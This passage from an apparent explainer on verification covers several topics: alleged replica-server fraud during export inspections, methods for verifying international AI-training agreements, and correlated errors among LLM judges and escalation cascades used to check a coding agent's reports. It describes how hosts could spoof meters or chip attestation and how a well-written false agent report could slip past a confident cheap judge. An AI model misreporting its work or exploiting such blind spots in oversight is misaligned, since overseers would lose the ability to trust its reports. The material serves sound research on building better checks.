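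Advance notice gave the group time to prepare. EconoTimes dates the recording of the sticker-swapping to 18 December 2025, the day before the Commerce Department's visit. Replicas, boxes and labels take time to arrange, so an inspector who gives only an hour's notice might find them half finished. Notice matters less if a deception can stay in place permanently, and the group had allegedly already made replicas for the August audit.

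If both inspections relied on labels and boxes, they were not fully independent, because the inspectors would have seen some of the same staged objects each time. A replica that passed the first inspection would probably have passed the second. The two visits might still have looked like independent confirmation, since a company and a government department had each sent people to see the servers.

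The expected sign may also have been present without anyone recognising it. AI servers earn money when they run, so thousands of them sitting in boxes ought to raise questions. Perhaps the buyer had a plausible explanation, such as a data centre that was not ready. EconoTimes reports an allegation that Sun answered questions during the Commerce Department's visit while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An inspector who relies on the host's explanations lets the host take part in the second step, deciding what the sign means.

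The inspections still made the alleged scheme harder to run. The group had to obtain thousands of replicas, rent space for them, forge documents and bring in more people, any of whom could later talk. Cameras also recorded part of the work, and prosecutors now have the pictures. Falsifying a spreadsheet would have left much less evidence. The compliance team was also right to look into data-centre space, because servers in use need power and cooling, which are harder to fake than stickers, but accepting leases as sufficient proof was a weakness.

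### What a visit to a data centre can establish

Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would face the same problem on a larger scale, because each would declare what its data centres contain and do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, covers data-centre inspections, methods that need less cooperation (such as satellite images and energy monitoring), and methods built into the chips.

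A visit is much better suited to some questions than to others.

| Question | What inspectors can establish on site | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are there? | A count, with tests of a random sample to confirm that the chips work | Chips at other sites, or chips that the host moved before the visit |
| Are there undeclared rooms? | Whether the floor plan, power cables and cooling pipes match the building | Whether there are undeclared buildings elsewhere |
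| How much could the site compute? | An upper limit, from the number and speed of the chips | How much of that capacity the host used |
| What did the site compute? | Very little, beyond what is running at the time | Which programs ran before the visit, and for whom |

The first two questions are about large objects that are hard to hide, so the error rates for hairline cracks barely apply to them. Rooms full of AI chips need thick power cables and a lot of cooling, and an inspector can follow both to where they end.

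Counting chips can sometimes also show whether a forbidden training run took place. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁵ calculations, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the limit, so inspectors who count the chips every three months could rule out a forbidden run there, provided that the host doesn't bring in more chips between visits or combine the site with others. A site with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in 28 hours, so inspectors could not tell from a correct count whether the host had broken the agreement between visits.

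Watching the chips at work would not help much either, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as one training a permitted model. The inspector is like the engineer who sees "python3 setup.py" in a permission prompt and can't tell what the script will do.

### Combining visits with sensors and reruns

See and colleagues cite research finding that people, sensors and computers usually inspect better together than any of them does alone. Proposals for verifying AI agreements also tend to combine methods, using each for the questions it can answer.

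Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out a three-part design. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory, in a form an inspector can later retrieve. The chip's owner keeps enough information about every training run to prove how it produced the models in those snapshots. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

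The second part lets inspectors test a declaration about past work. The owner declares the training data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model. The inspectors choose two successive copies, repeat the training between them and check that the result nearly matches the later copy. They can do this for a few randomly chosen stretches, which takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

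A rerun can show that a declared job is genuine, but it can't reveal a job that the owner left out. The snapshots are meant to reveal such jobs, because a snapshot from an undeclared run matches nothing in the owner's records. Inspectors can find one by reading a small sample of chips. If an undeclared run used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, and each still held a snapshot from that run, then reading 460 chips at random would find at least one of those snapshots 99% of the time.

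Inspectors can also use power meters and similar sensors to compare the work the chips did with the work the owner declared. Over 30 days, the site with 100,000 chips has a capacity of 3 million chip-days. Suppose the meters show 2.4 million chip-days of use, and the declared jobs, which inspectors have confirmed by rerunning parts of them, account for 2.2 million. The unexplained 200,000 chip-days are only 8% of the measured work, but at full speed they amount to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than the agreement allows for a single run.

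By the same numbers, meters that read 5% too low would hide about 120,000 chip-days, just enough for a run at the limit. Power use also depends on the type of job and on the cooling, so inspectors would have to decide whether a gap of a few percent was a hidden run or a harmless mistake. Inspector 2 failed at this same second step on the aircraft panels, and inspectors would still have to make the decision if they had more sensors.

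The evidence from each of these methods can also be faked. A host could feed a meter false readings or alter the software that saves the snapshots. Some designs would have a chip prove its identity by answering a question with a secret key stored inside it, which a sticker could not do. But a replica with a network connection could pass the question to the real chip in another country and send back the answer. An inspector would have to cut the connection or time the reply precisely enough to rule out a distant source.

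Visits are useful even though they can't show what the chips computed. Inspectors can check the seals on a meter, compare its readings with those from their own instrument, disconnect a server before testing it, and take a few chips away for examination. A remote analyst can do none of this and has to trust that the data come from the equipment the host declared.

The alleged server scheme would have undermined Shavit's third part, the tracking of chips. Inspectors could verify every declared data centre and still miss servers that were running in one country while the paperwork placed them in another. To catch this, someone has to compare the manufacturer's sales records with working machines, often enough that a buyer can't show the same machines twice.

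## Why do different tiers make the same mistakes?

The two alleged inspections of the replica servers could have reached the same wrong conclusion, because the inspectors would have seen the same staged boxes. Other kinds of tiers can also have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong about the same cases more often than independent judges would be.

Suppose the LLM judge and the engineer in the running example are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 declarations. If their mistakes were independent, the engineer would also be wrong on about 10 of the judge's 100 mistakes and could correct the other 90. If they share 45 mistakes, the engineer can correct only 55, although both tiers are still 90% accurate.

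Statisticians express this overlap as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the tiers' errors are independent and 1 when the tiers always make mistakes together. For tiers with the same error rate, *r* is the number of shared mistakes beyond what chance would produce, divided by the largest that number could be. Here *r* is (45 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.39.

### Five sources of shared mistakes

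| What the tiers share | How it could affect a check on the coding agent's report | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A test script writes a file outside the project, but the log doesn't record it. Every tier that reads only the log passes the claim that nothing changed there. | Looking at the machine's disk |
| Criterion | The judge and the engineer both treat passing tests as proof that the job is done, though no test covers the feature the user asked for. | Agreeing beforehand what the declaration has to mean |
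| Training or schooling | The agent and the judge both learned from old documentation that a command only previews its changes. The current version makes them. | Running the command, or asking someone with a different background |
| Hard cases | A script deletes an outside file through a long chain of function calls. All the evidence is there, but the judge and the engineer both lose track of it. | More time, or a tool that traces the calls |
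| An earlier verdict | The engineer reads the judge's note that all claims are true before opening the files. | Hiding the note until the engineer has reached a verdict |

Buying a second judge from another company mainly addresses the third source. Asking the same judge again addresses even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models judged each of 250 items repeatedly, and a model's repeated verdicts on an item were strongly correlated in every setting.

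### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Averaging the verdicts of *k* independent judges divides the variance by *k*. If the judges' errors are correlated, the part they share doesn't average out, so the variance is divided by a smaller number, which the formula gives.

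Nine judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Two tiers with the same correlation are equivalent to 2 / 1.391, or about 1.4. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The effective number of independent votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the judges are. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, so the pair counted as about 1.8 independent votes. The testers would still have stopped only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, because they missed most dangerous commands of any kind.

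### Nine judges and 3,000 items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, and on a third dataset where the models chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, whose most common answer counted as correct.

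Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if each judge had kept its own error rates but voted independently.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Simulated independent vote | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence collection | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Second sentence collection | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Choice of hypothesis | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

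The real panel scored 7.6 to 22 percentage points lower than the independent panel. The real panel barely beat its best member on the first dataset and did worse than its best member on the other two.

On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed, so unanimity did indicate higher accuracy. But nine independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer, and these nine did so on 29 of the 319 items. An operator who closes every unanimous case without further checks would accept those mistakes.

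Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, so together they count as about 1.25 independent votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16 and count as about 1.7. It therefore seems better to measure the correlation between two models than to infer it from which companies made them. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

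Kohli reports that human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the models, but the method favours the humans. The calculation draws ten labels per item from the pooled answers without tracking who gave them, which hides any habits that some annotators share. It then scores those labels against the majority answer of the same hundred people, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct. Using ten labels instead of nine also helps the humans slightly, since nine would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes at the same correlations. The comparison shows that individual people depart from the majority in more varied ways than models do, but it can't detect blind spots that most people share.

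### More accurate models and more similar mistakes

Replacing both tiers with better models should reduce mistakes, but the remaining ones may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture.

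*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Their measure subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance given their accuracy, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity still rose from the weakest band to the strongest.

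Shared mistakes can make a judge too generous. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge on an escalation ladder could likewise pass an agent's false declaration because the judge would have made the same mistake.

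Better models can still be worth having, even if their errors overlap more. Suppose each tier's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of declarations that both tiers get wrong falls from 7.2% to 5.5%, but the higher tier is now right on only 45% of the lower tier's mistakes, down from 64%. These correlations are invented, and the models that both groups tested are well behind today's, so their results can't be used to estimate the current overlap.

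### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the judges appear to share an error. If a question has no clear answer, good judges may settle on a reasonable answer that differs from the recorded one.

A few bad labels can make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. If nine judges are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, mislabeling 5% of the questions will produce an apparent correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. The panel will then seem to be worth three votes instead of nine. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found bad labels in several widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests on which Goel and colleagues measured the trend.

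Errors in the answer key could also produce part of that trend. If the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, a model that knows half of the true answers has about 500 apparent errors, 15 of which are really correct answers. A model that knows 90% has about 125 apparent errors, 27 of which are correct answers that other good models also give. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation but doesn't rule out errors in the key. Kim and colleagues found the trend in a third dataset, where models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, but the correct ratings there were partly a matter of opinion. The direction of the trend seems fairly well supported, but its size is less certain.

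In one of several checks for difficulty and ambiguity, Kohli used disagreement among the hundred annotators to measure how hard each item was, then shuffled each judge's mistakes among items of similar difficulty. This preserves any correlation due to that difficulty and removes the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. In a separate calculation, difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the real and the independent panel on the first dataset, or 13.5% with finer bands of difficulty. At least about two-thirds of the gap remained unexplained on every dataset.

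The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clear items, where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers. The RewardBench result is weaker evidence than it looks because the panel was right on 92.7% of those items, and a small share of wrong labels distorts the correlation most when judges are this accurate.

The 51 items in the first dataset that every judge got wrong are the most likely to have bad labels. In 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators chose the answer counted as correct, so ambiguity was clearly a factor. Removing all 51 would be a generous allowance for it. If the judges are assumed to be equally accurate, this would lower the average correlation to roughly 0.31 and make the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, still far from nine.

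Disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates difficulty from how often other models fail. It then tests whether two models fail together more often than that difficulty would predict, giving most weight to questions that other models found easy. This should also reduce the effect of wrong labels, because most good models will be marked wrong on a mislabelled question, and the method will then treat it as hard. Among 18 models from six families, the overlap in failures was still statistically significant. The method may understate the problem for a ladder, because it discounts mistakes that nearly all models make, which another model can't correct.

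### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An older experiment with human programmers answers the objection about labels more cleanly. Since the late 1970s, some engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

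Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

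If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, almost ten times as often, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. An error in the reference program is an unlikely explanation, because six of the 27 programs agreed with it on all million tests and would have to contain the same error.

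About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes, so having the same teacher can't explain all of the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer while leaving the common ones. A lower tier of an escalation ladder may do the same if it catches an agent's odd mistakes but lets through those that would also look right to the next reviewer.

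The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. The question matters again because LLMs have made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with generating many versions of the same program.

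### Four experts and one fingerprint

Experienced specialists can also repeat each other's mistakes, as the FBI found after terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains how the FBI wrongly matched the print to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

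A computer searched the FBI's databases, which held millions of prints, and returned a list of 20 candidates that included Mayfield. One examiner declared a match, a second verified it and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court then appointed an outside expert, who agreed with the match on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

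The case was unusually hard because as many as ten features of the print fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The computer search had made such a coincidence more likely. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the program returned the closest prints that were, including Mayfield's, which was similar enough to mislead an expert. The first examiner then began to see further features in the blurred print that were visible only in Mayfield's. The FBI's examiners also explained away differences that should have ruled out a match.

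Knowing the earlier verdict may also have contributed. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The unit's head did not carry out a full examination and admitted that respect for the two examiners had biased the review. In thousands of identifications since taking over the unit in 2001, the head had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. As in the earlier arithmetic, a verifier who almost never disagrees adds little evidence by agreeing.

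The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But the court had asked that expert to review an existing identification, so the expert presumably knew what the FBI had concluded. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the influence of earlier verdicts and how much from the similarity of the prints.

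On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the print with Mayfield's and reached a negative result. The FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish laboratory doubted the match. They gave more weight to their own agreement than to the only verdict from outside their laboratory.

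### A different kind of evidence

An operator can try to get a different verdict by giving one tier different evidence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven LLM judges decide whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen judge with a program that ran about a fifth of the available tests on each piece. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, but its effective number of votes hardly changed, going from 2.61 to 2.57.

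The whole gain came from cases where the judges had split four to three, because changing one vote can't reverse a larger majority. In these cases, which were 16% of the total, the panel was right 62.1% of the time and the partial test run was right 81.7% of the time. In one of them, four judges rejected a correct formula for counting numbers that begin or end with 1, and one of the four had derived a wrong formula. The test program ran the code and accepted it.

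Overall accuracy rose to 85.6% when the test run decided all the close votes, acting as the higher tier of a small ladder. The average correlation did not predict this gain, because the test run's errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with each other (0.28). The test run helped because it was much more accurate on the cases it received.

The trial favoured the tests because Shu took them from the full set that defined which code was correct. They could miss a fault but could never reject correct code, which an engineer's own tests might do. Running only the higher tier, the partial tests, on everything gave the right answer 87.6% of the time, more often than the ladder did. The tests were more accurate than a judge and also much faster, taking 49 milliseconds per run compared with nearly six seconds for a judge's verdict.

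## Does it help when one LLM judge escalates to another?

The test program in Shu's experiment was a useful higher tier because it could run the code. Many declarations can't be checked this way. If a coding agent reports that it followed the user's style guide throughout, a person or a model has to read the code and judge whether it did. To avoid paying a person for this, operators often escalate from a cheap LLM judge to a more expensive one that reads the same text.

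A cascade of this kind handles each declaration in four steps:

1. The cheap judge gives a verdict, such as "false".
2. It also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, usually the probability it assigns to that verdict.
3. A program compares the score with a threshold, say 0.9, and keeps the verdict if the score is at least that high.
4. If the score is lower, a more expensive judge, called the fallback, reads the declaration, and its verdict replaces the cheap judge's.

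If the cheap judge costs 1% as much as the fallback and escalates 30% of the declarations, the cascade costs 31% as much as sending every declaration to the fallback.

In the cascades below, the fallback judge can't copy the cheap judge's verdict because it doesn't receive it, but both judges read the same evidence.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

The threshold works only if the cheap judge is less confident when it is wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found in *Trust or Escalate* that language models estimate their own reliability poorly. Their judges read two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. On one dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of about 22 percentage points.

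Jung and colleagues therefore ask the judge the same question repeatedly, typically five times. Each request begins with a few example comparisons and one human annotator's choices on them, so each answer simulates a different annotator. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning answer. If the simulated annotators disagree, the score falls towards 0.5.

This reduced GPT-4's average error in confidence from about 22 points to 9.5. Examples with randomly assigned choices reduced it to 11.3, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from averaging several requests rather than imitating real people. Imitation mattered more on a dataset of summaries, where random choices cut the error from about 20 points to 7.9 and real choices cut it to 3.9.

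The next step is to set the threshold. Suppose an operator will tolerate 10% disagreement with people and has 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The operator starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At one setting, the judge is confident enough to decide 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The true rate could be higher, so the operator calculates an upper limit at 90% confidence. This limit is about 8.8%, which is below 10%, so the operator lowers the threshold again. The judge now decides 240 comparisons and disagrees on 19, or 7.9%. That rate is also below 10%, but its upper limit is 10.6%, so the operator goes back to the previous setting.

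The same procedure gives each judge in a cascade its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict.

Allowing for luck makes a large difference. On the summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set GPT-4's threshold using only the observed rate, it met the target in 47.5% of the splits. The cascade, which used the upper limit, met it in 90.8%.

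The guarantee covers only the cases the cascade decides. On conversations between people and chatbots, with a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63% of comparisons. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all comparisons, but that figure includes the difficult ones the cascade left undecided. People also disagreed more about the undecided comparisons. In an analysis with a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90.2% on the others.

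A stronger judge at the top let the cascade decide more comparisons but did not make those decisions more accurate. With a target of 80% agreement with people, a cascade that ended with GPT-4 decided 77.6% of the comparisons, while one built entirely from weaker models decided 68.3%. Both agreed with people about 80% of the time on the comparisons they decided, because their thresholds were set for the same target.

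The guarantee also concerns agreement with human labels, not truth. If annotators tend to choose a confident report over an accurate one, a judge that meets the target will tend to do the same. The arithmetic would also work with labels that recorded whether each declaration was true, but someone would first have to establish which declarations were true.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee applies only to average accuracy. Suppose the cascade decides 900 routine claims about test results with 97% accuracy and 100 claims about files outside the project with 30% accuracy. It is right on 903 of 1,000 claims and meets a 90% target, even though it is wrong on most claims about outside files.

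The calibration cases also have to resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and judged responses from others, and the cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. Switching chatbots is a fairly mild change compared with training an agent to write reports that the judge will approve.

### Matching GPT-6 at a lower cost

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested cascades with more recent models. Their cheap judge was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The fallback was OpenAI's GPT-6, set to low reasoning effort. A thousand judgments cost about 4 cents with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6.

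The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs of responses, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs. Most of these came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The rest came from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct and the questions involve specialist knowledge, logic, mathematics or code. Jev judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the cascade averaged the results. The last row of the table comes from a later live test on two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers.

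| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both, 1,610 pairs | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |
| Live test, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The whole gain came from RewardBench, where the cascade got 17 more pairs right than GPT-6. On JudgeBench it got two fewer right. Escalation still helped on JudgeBench, where it closed 94% of the 12-point gap between Jev and GPT-6, but an operator who could afford GPT-6 for every pair would have gained no accuracy there by putting Jev in front of it.

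For the live test, Li and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs from each new set to choose a threshold, and required strong evidence that the cascade would score no more than two points below GPT-6. The resulting thresholds were strict, 0.95 and 0.99, and the cascade escalated three-quarters of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched GPT-6 exactly, and both gave 56 wrong verdicts on 570 pairs. The cascade cost a quarter less than GPT-6 alone but saved almost no time, with a typical verdict taking 1.87 seconds instead of 1.91.

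A less carefully chosen threshold can make the cascade score well below its fallback. With GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, as the fallback, the threshold chosen from the 96 labelled pairs was 0.7. The cascade then escalated only 28.5% of the JudgeBench pairs and scored 4.8 points below its fallback on them. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs largely determined the threshold. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the cascade needed no escalation on RewardBench but had to escalate 90% of the pairs on JudgeBench.

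### Jev's most confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the same cheap judge on a different kind of work, with less encouraging results. They had it make 5,003 judgments on nine panels, which were collections of essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and exam answers that people had already assessed. Each judgment applied one criterion to one text, often on a scale of several levels. Three fast, low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same items.

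On each of the seven panels with graded scales, the researchers picked out Jev's 12 most confident errors. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer exactly. Judges that are all a bit too harsh would often make the same mistake anyway, so the researchers also calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct level. From those rates, they would have expected 50.3% of the verdicts to match. When they repeated the test with the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

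A cascade accepts its cheap judge's most confident verdicts, including the wrong ones. Raising the confidence threshold enough to escalate these errors would cost more but correct few of them, because the fallback judge usually gives the same answer.

The cascades therefore gained little. With the fast models as fallbacks, the best cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge on its panel by 2.7 points. When the researchers used more expensive models from the same three companies, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge of either price level by more than 1.7 points. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same items they used to measure the gain. When they chose the thresholds on half the items and tested them on the other half, the cascades from Jev to the fast models did worse than the best single judge on six of the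 nine panels, in one case by 7.3 points. Cascades did save money, though. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost.

Some of the repeated errors may be reasonable answers. On the panels with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. But an operator can't tell whether an answer is reasonable or wrong by escalating it to a judge that interprets the criterion the same way.

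### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues' gain of 0.9 points over GPT-6 is smaller than the 2.7 points that Rao and Callison-Burch consider disappointing, and in both studies a cascade rarely beat the best single judge by much. The studies differ mainly in how much better the fallback was than the cheap judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was far better than Jev, while on the graded panels the LLM judges were often no better than the model meant to escalate to them.

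The choice of fallback models may explain part of this. Li and colleagues used one of the strongest models available, while Rao and Callison-Burch used fast and mid-priced ones and tested no flagship model. But Li and colleagues' comparison of Jev and GPT-6 by type of question shows that the task also matters when the models stay the same.

| What the judge has to assess | GPT-6's lead over Jev, in percentage points |
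|---|---|
| Quality of a chat response | −2.2 |
| Whether a response refuses a harmful request | −2.0 |
| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | 7.0 |
| Code | 12.9 |
| Mathematics | 14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 27.6 |

Jev does about as well as the other model when the answer is visible in the text, but worse when it has to work something out. This holds even within programming, where both models were right on 99% to 100% of code comparisons with a visible bug, but Jev trailed by 21.4 points on problems where the judge had to trace what the code would do. A fallback that reasons at greater length can help with problems like these.

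Escalation helps only if the first judge is wrong often enough, and that threshold can vary widely. GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong in a single pass, and misjudged only 9 of the 275 that Jev got right. At those rates, escalating a group of pairs to GPT-6 helps if Jev is wrong on more than about 4% of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the threshold for escalating grades on learners' essays from the Decider to Google's fast model was 83%.

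Extra reasoning helps less when a task is hard because its criterion is vague. In the essay panel, human raters put 36.3% of the judgments in the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three LLM judges put at most 4.2% there. The raters may have followed conventions for giving high marks that were missing from the text the models received. A judge can't deduce such a convention by thinking longer about an essay. When Rao and Callison-Burch set the LLM judges to high reasoning effort, the judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's most confident errors, slightly more than before. One version of the Decider was an exception, grading the essays about as accurately as the human raters did, and the researchers can't explain why.

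GPT-6 also shares Jev's most confident mistakes. Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 of the items that Li and colleagues tested, and on all but two of these, both judges were right or both were wrong. The shared mistakes did little harm because only about 2% of these verdicts were wrong, but they would do more on a task where Jev makes many confident errors.

Polished writing can also make a judge confident enough in a wrong verdict that it doesn't escalate. Li and colleagues varied the style of the answers in each pair without changing their content. Among verdicts made with at least 0.9 confidence, Jev was wrong on 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the wrong answer was. GPT-6 was much harder to mislead in this way, but confident verdicts are never escalated to it. An agent's well-written false report could likewise stay at the lowest tier.

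Escalation could help least on general prose with no reference text. Three judges, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, judged whether 200 chatbot responses contained invented facts. They agreed with the human labels 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev was no more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have separated them. On summaries, which the judges could compare with the source document, all three agreed with about 69% or 70% of the labels.

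These experiments used short texts and finished answers, and Li and colleagues did not test judges on the long records that agents produce, so sorting the coding agent's declarations in the same way is tentative. A cheap judge can check the log to see whether all tests passed. Checking that a script touches nothing outside the project may require following a chain of function calls, so a stronger reasoner is worth paying for, provided that it has the script. If the agent says the code is "clean and production-ready", two judges may agree because they apply the same standard of clean code, which may differ from the user's.

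### Calling a third judge when two disagree

Some ladders escalate cases when judges disagree, instead of using a confidence score. Two judges assess every case, and a third, called an arbitrator, decides only the cases they disagree on. This avoids relying on a judge's estimate of its own reliability, and it can catch one judge's confident mistake if the other judge doesn't make it too.

Suppose the two judges are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 declarations and share 45 of those mistakes, as in the earlier example. Each judge also makes 55 mistakes that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 110 declarations, which go to the arbitrator. If the arbitrator is right on 90% of these, it makes 11 errors, and the ladder makes 56 including the 45 shared mistakes. If it is right on only half, it makes 55 errors, and the ladder makes 100, the same as either judge alone. A judge that is 90% accurate in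 general may do much worse on declarations where two similar judges disagree.

The arbitrator never receives the 45 shared mistakes, however accurate it is. An arbitration ladder built from Jev and one of Rao and Callison-Burch's LLM judges would have had an extreme form of this problem. The LLM judges disagreed with Jev in only 10 of 252 verdicts on Jev's most confident errors, so about 4% of those errors would have reached an arbitrator.

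Arbitration can also cost more than a cascade, because it runs two judges on every declaration before calling the arbitrator, whereas a cascade runs only the cheap judge on most of them. The extra money is well spent only if the two judges make different mistakes.

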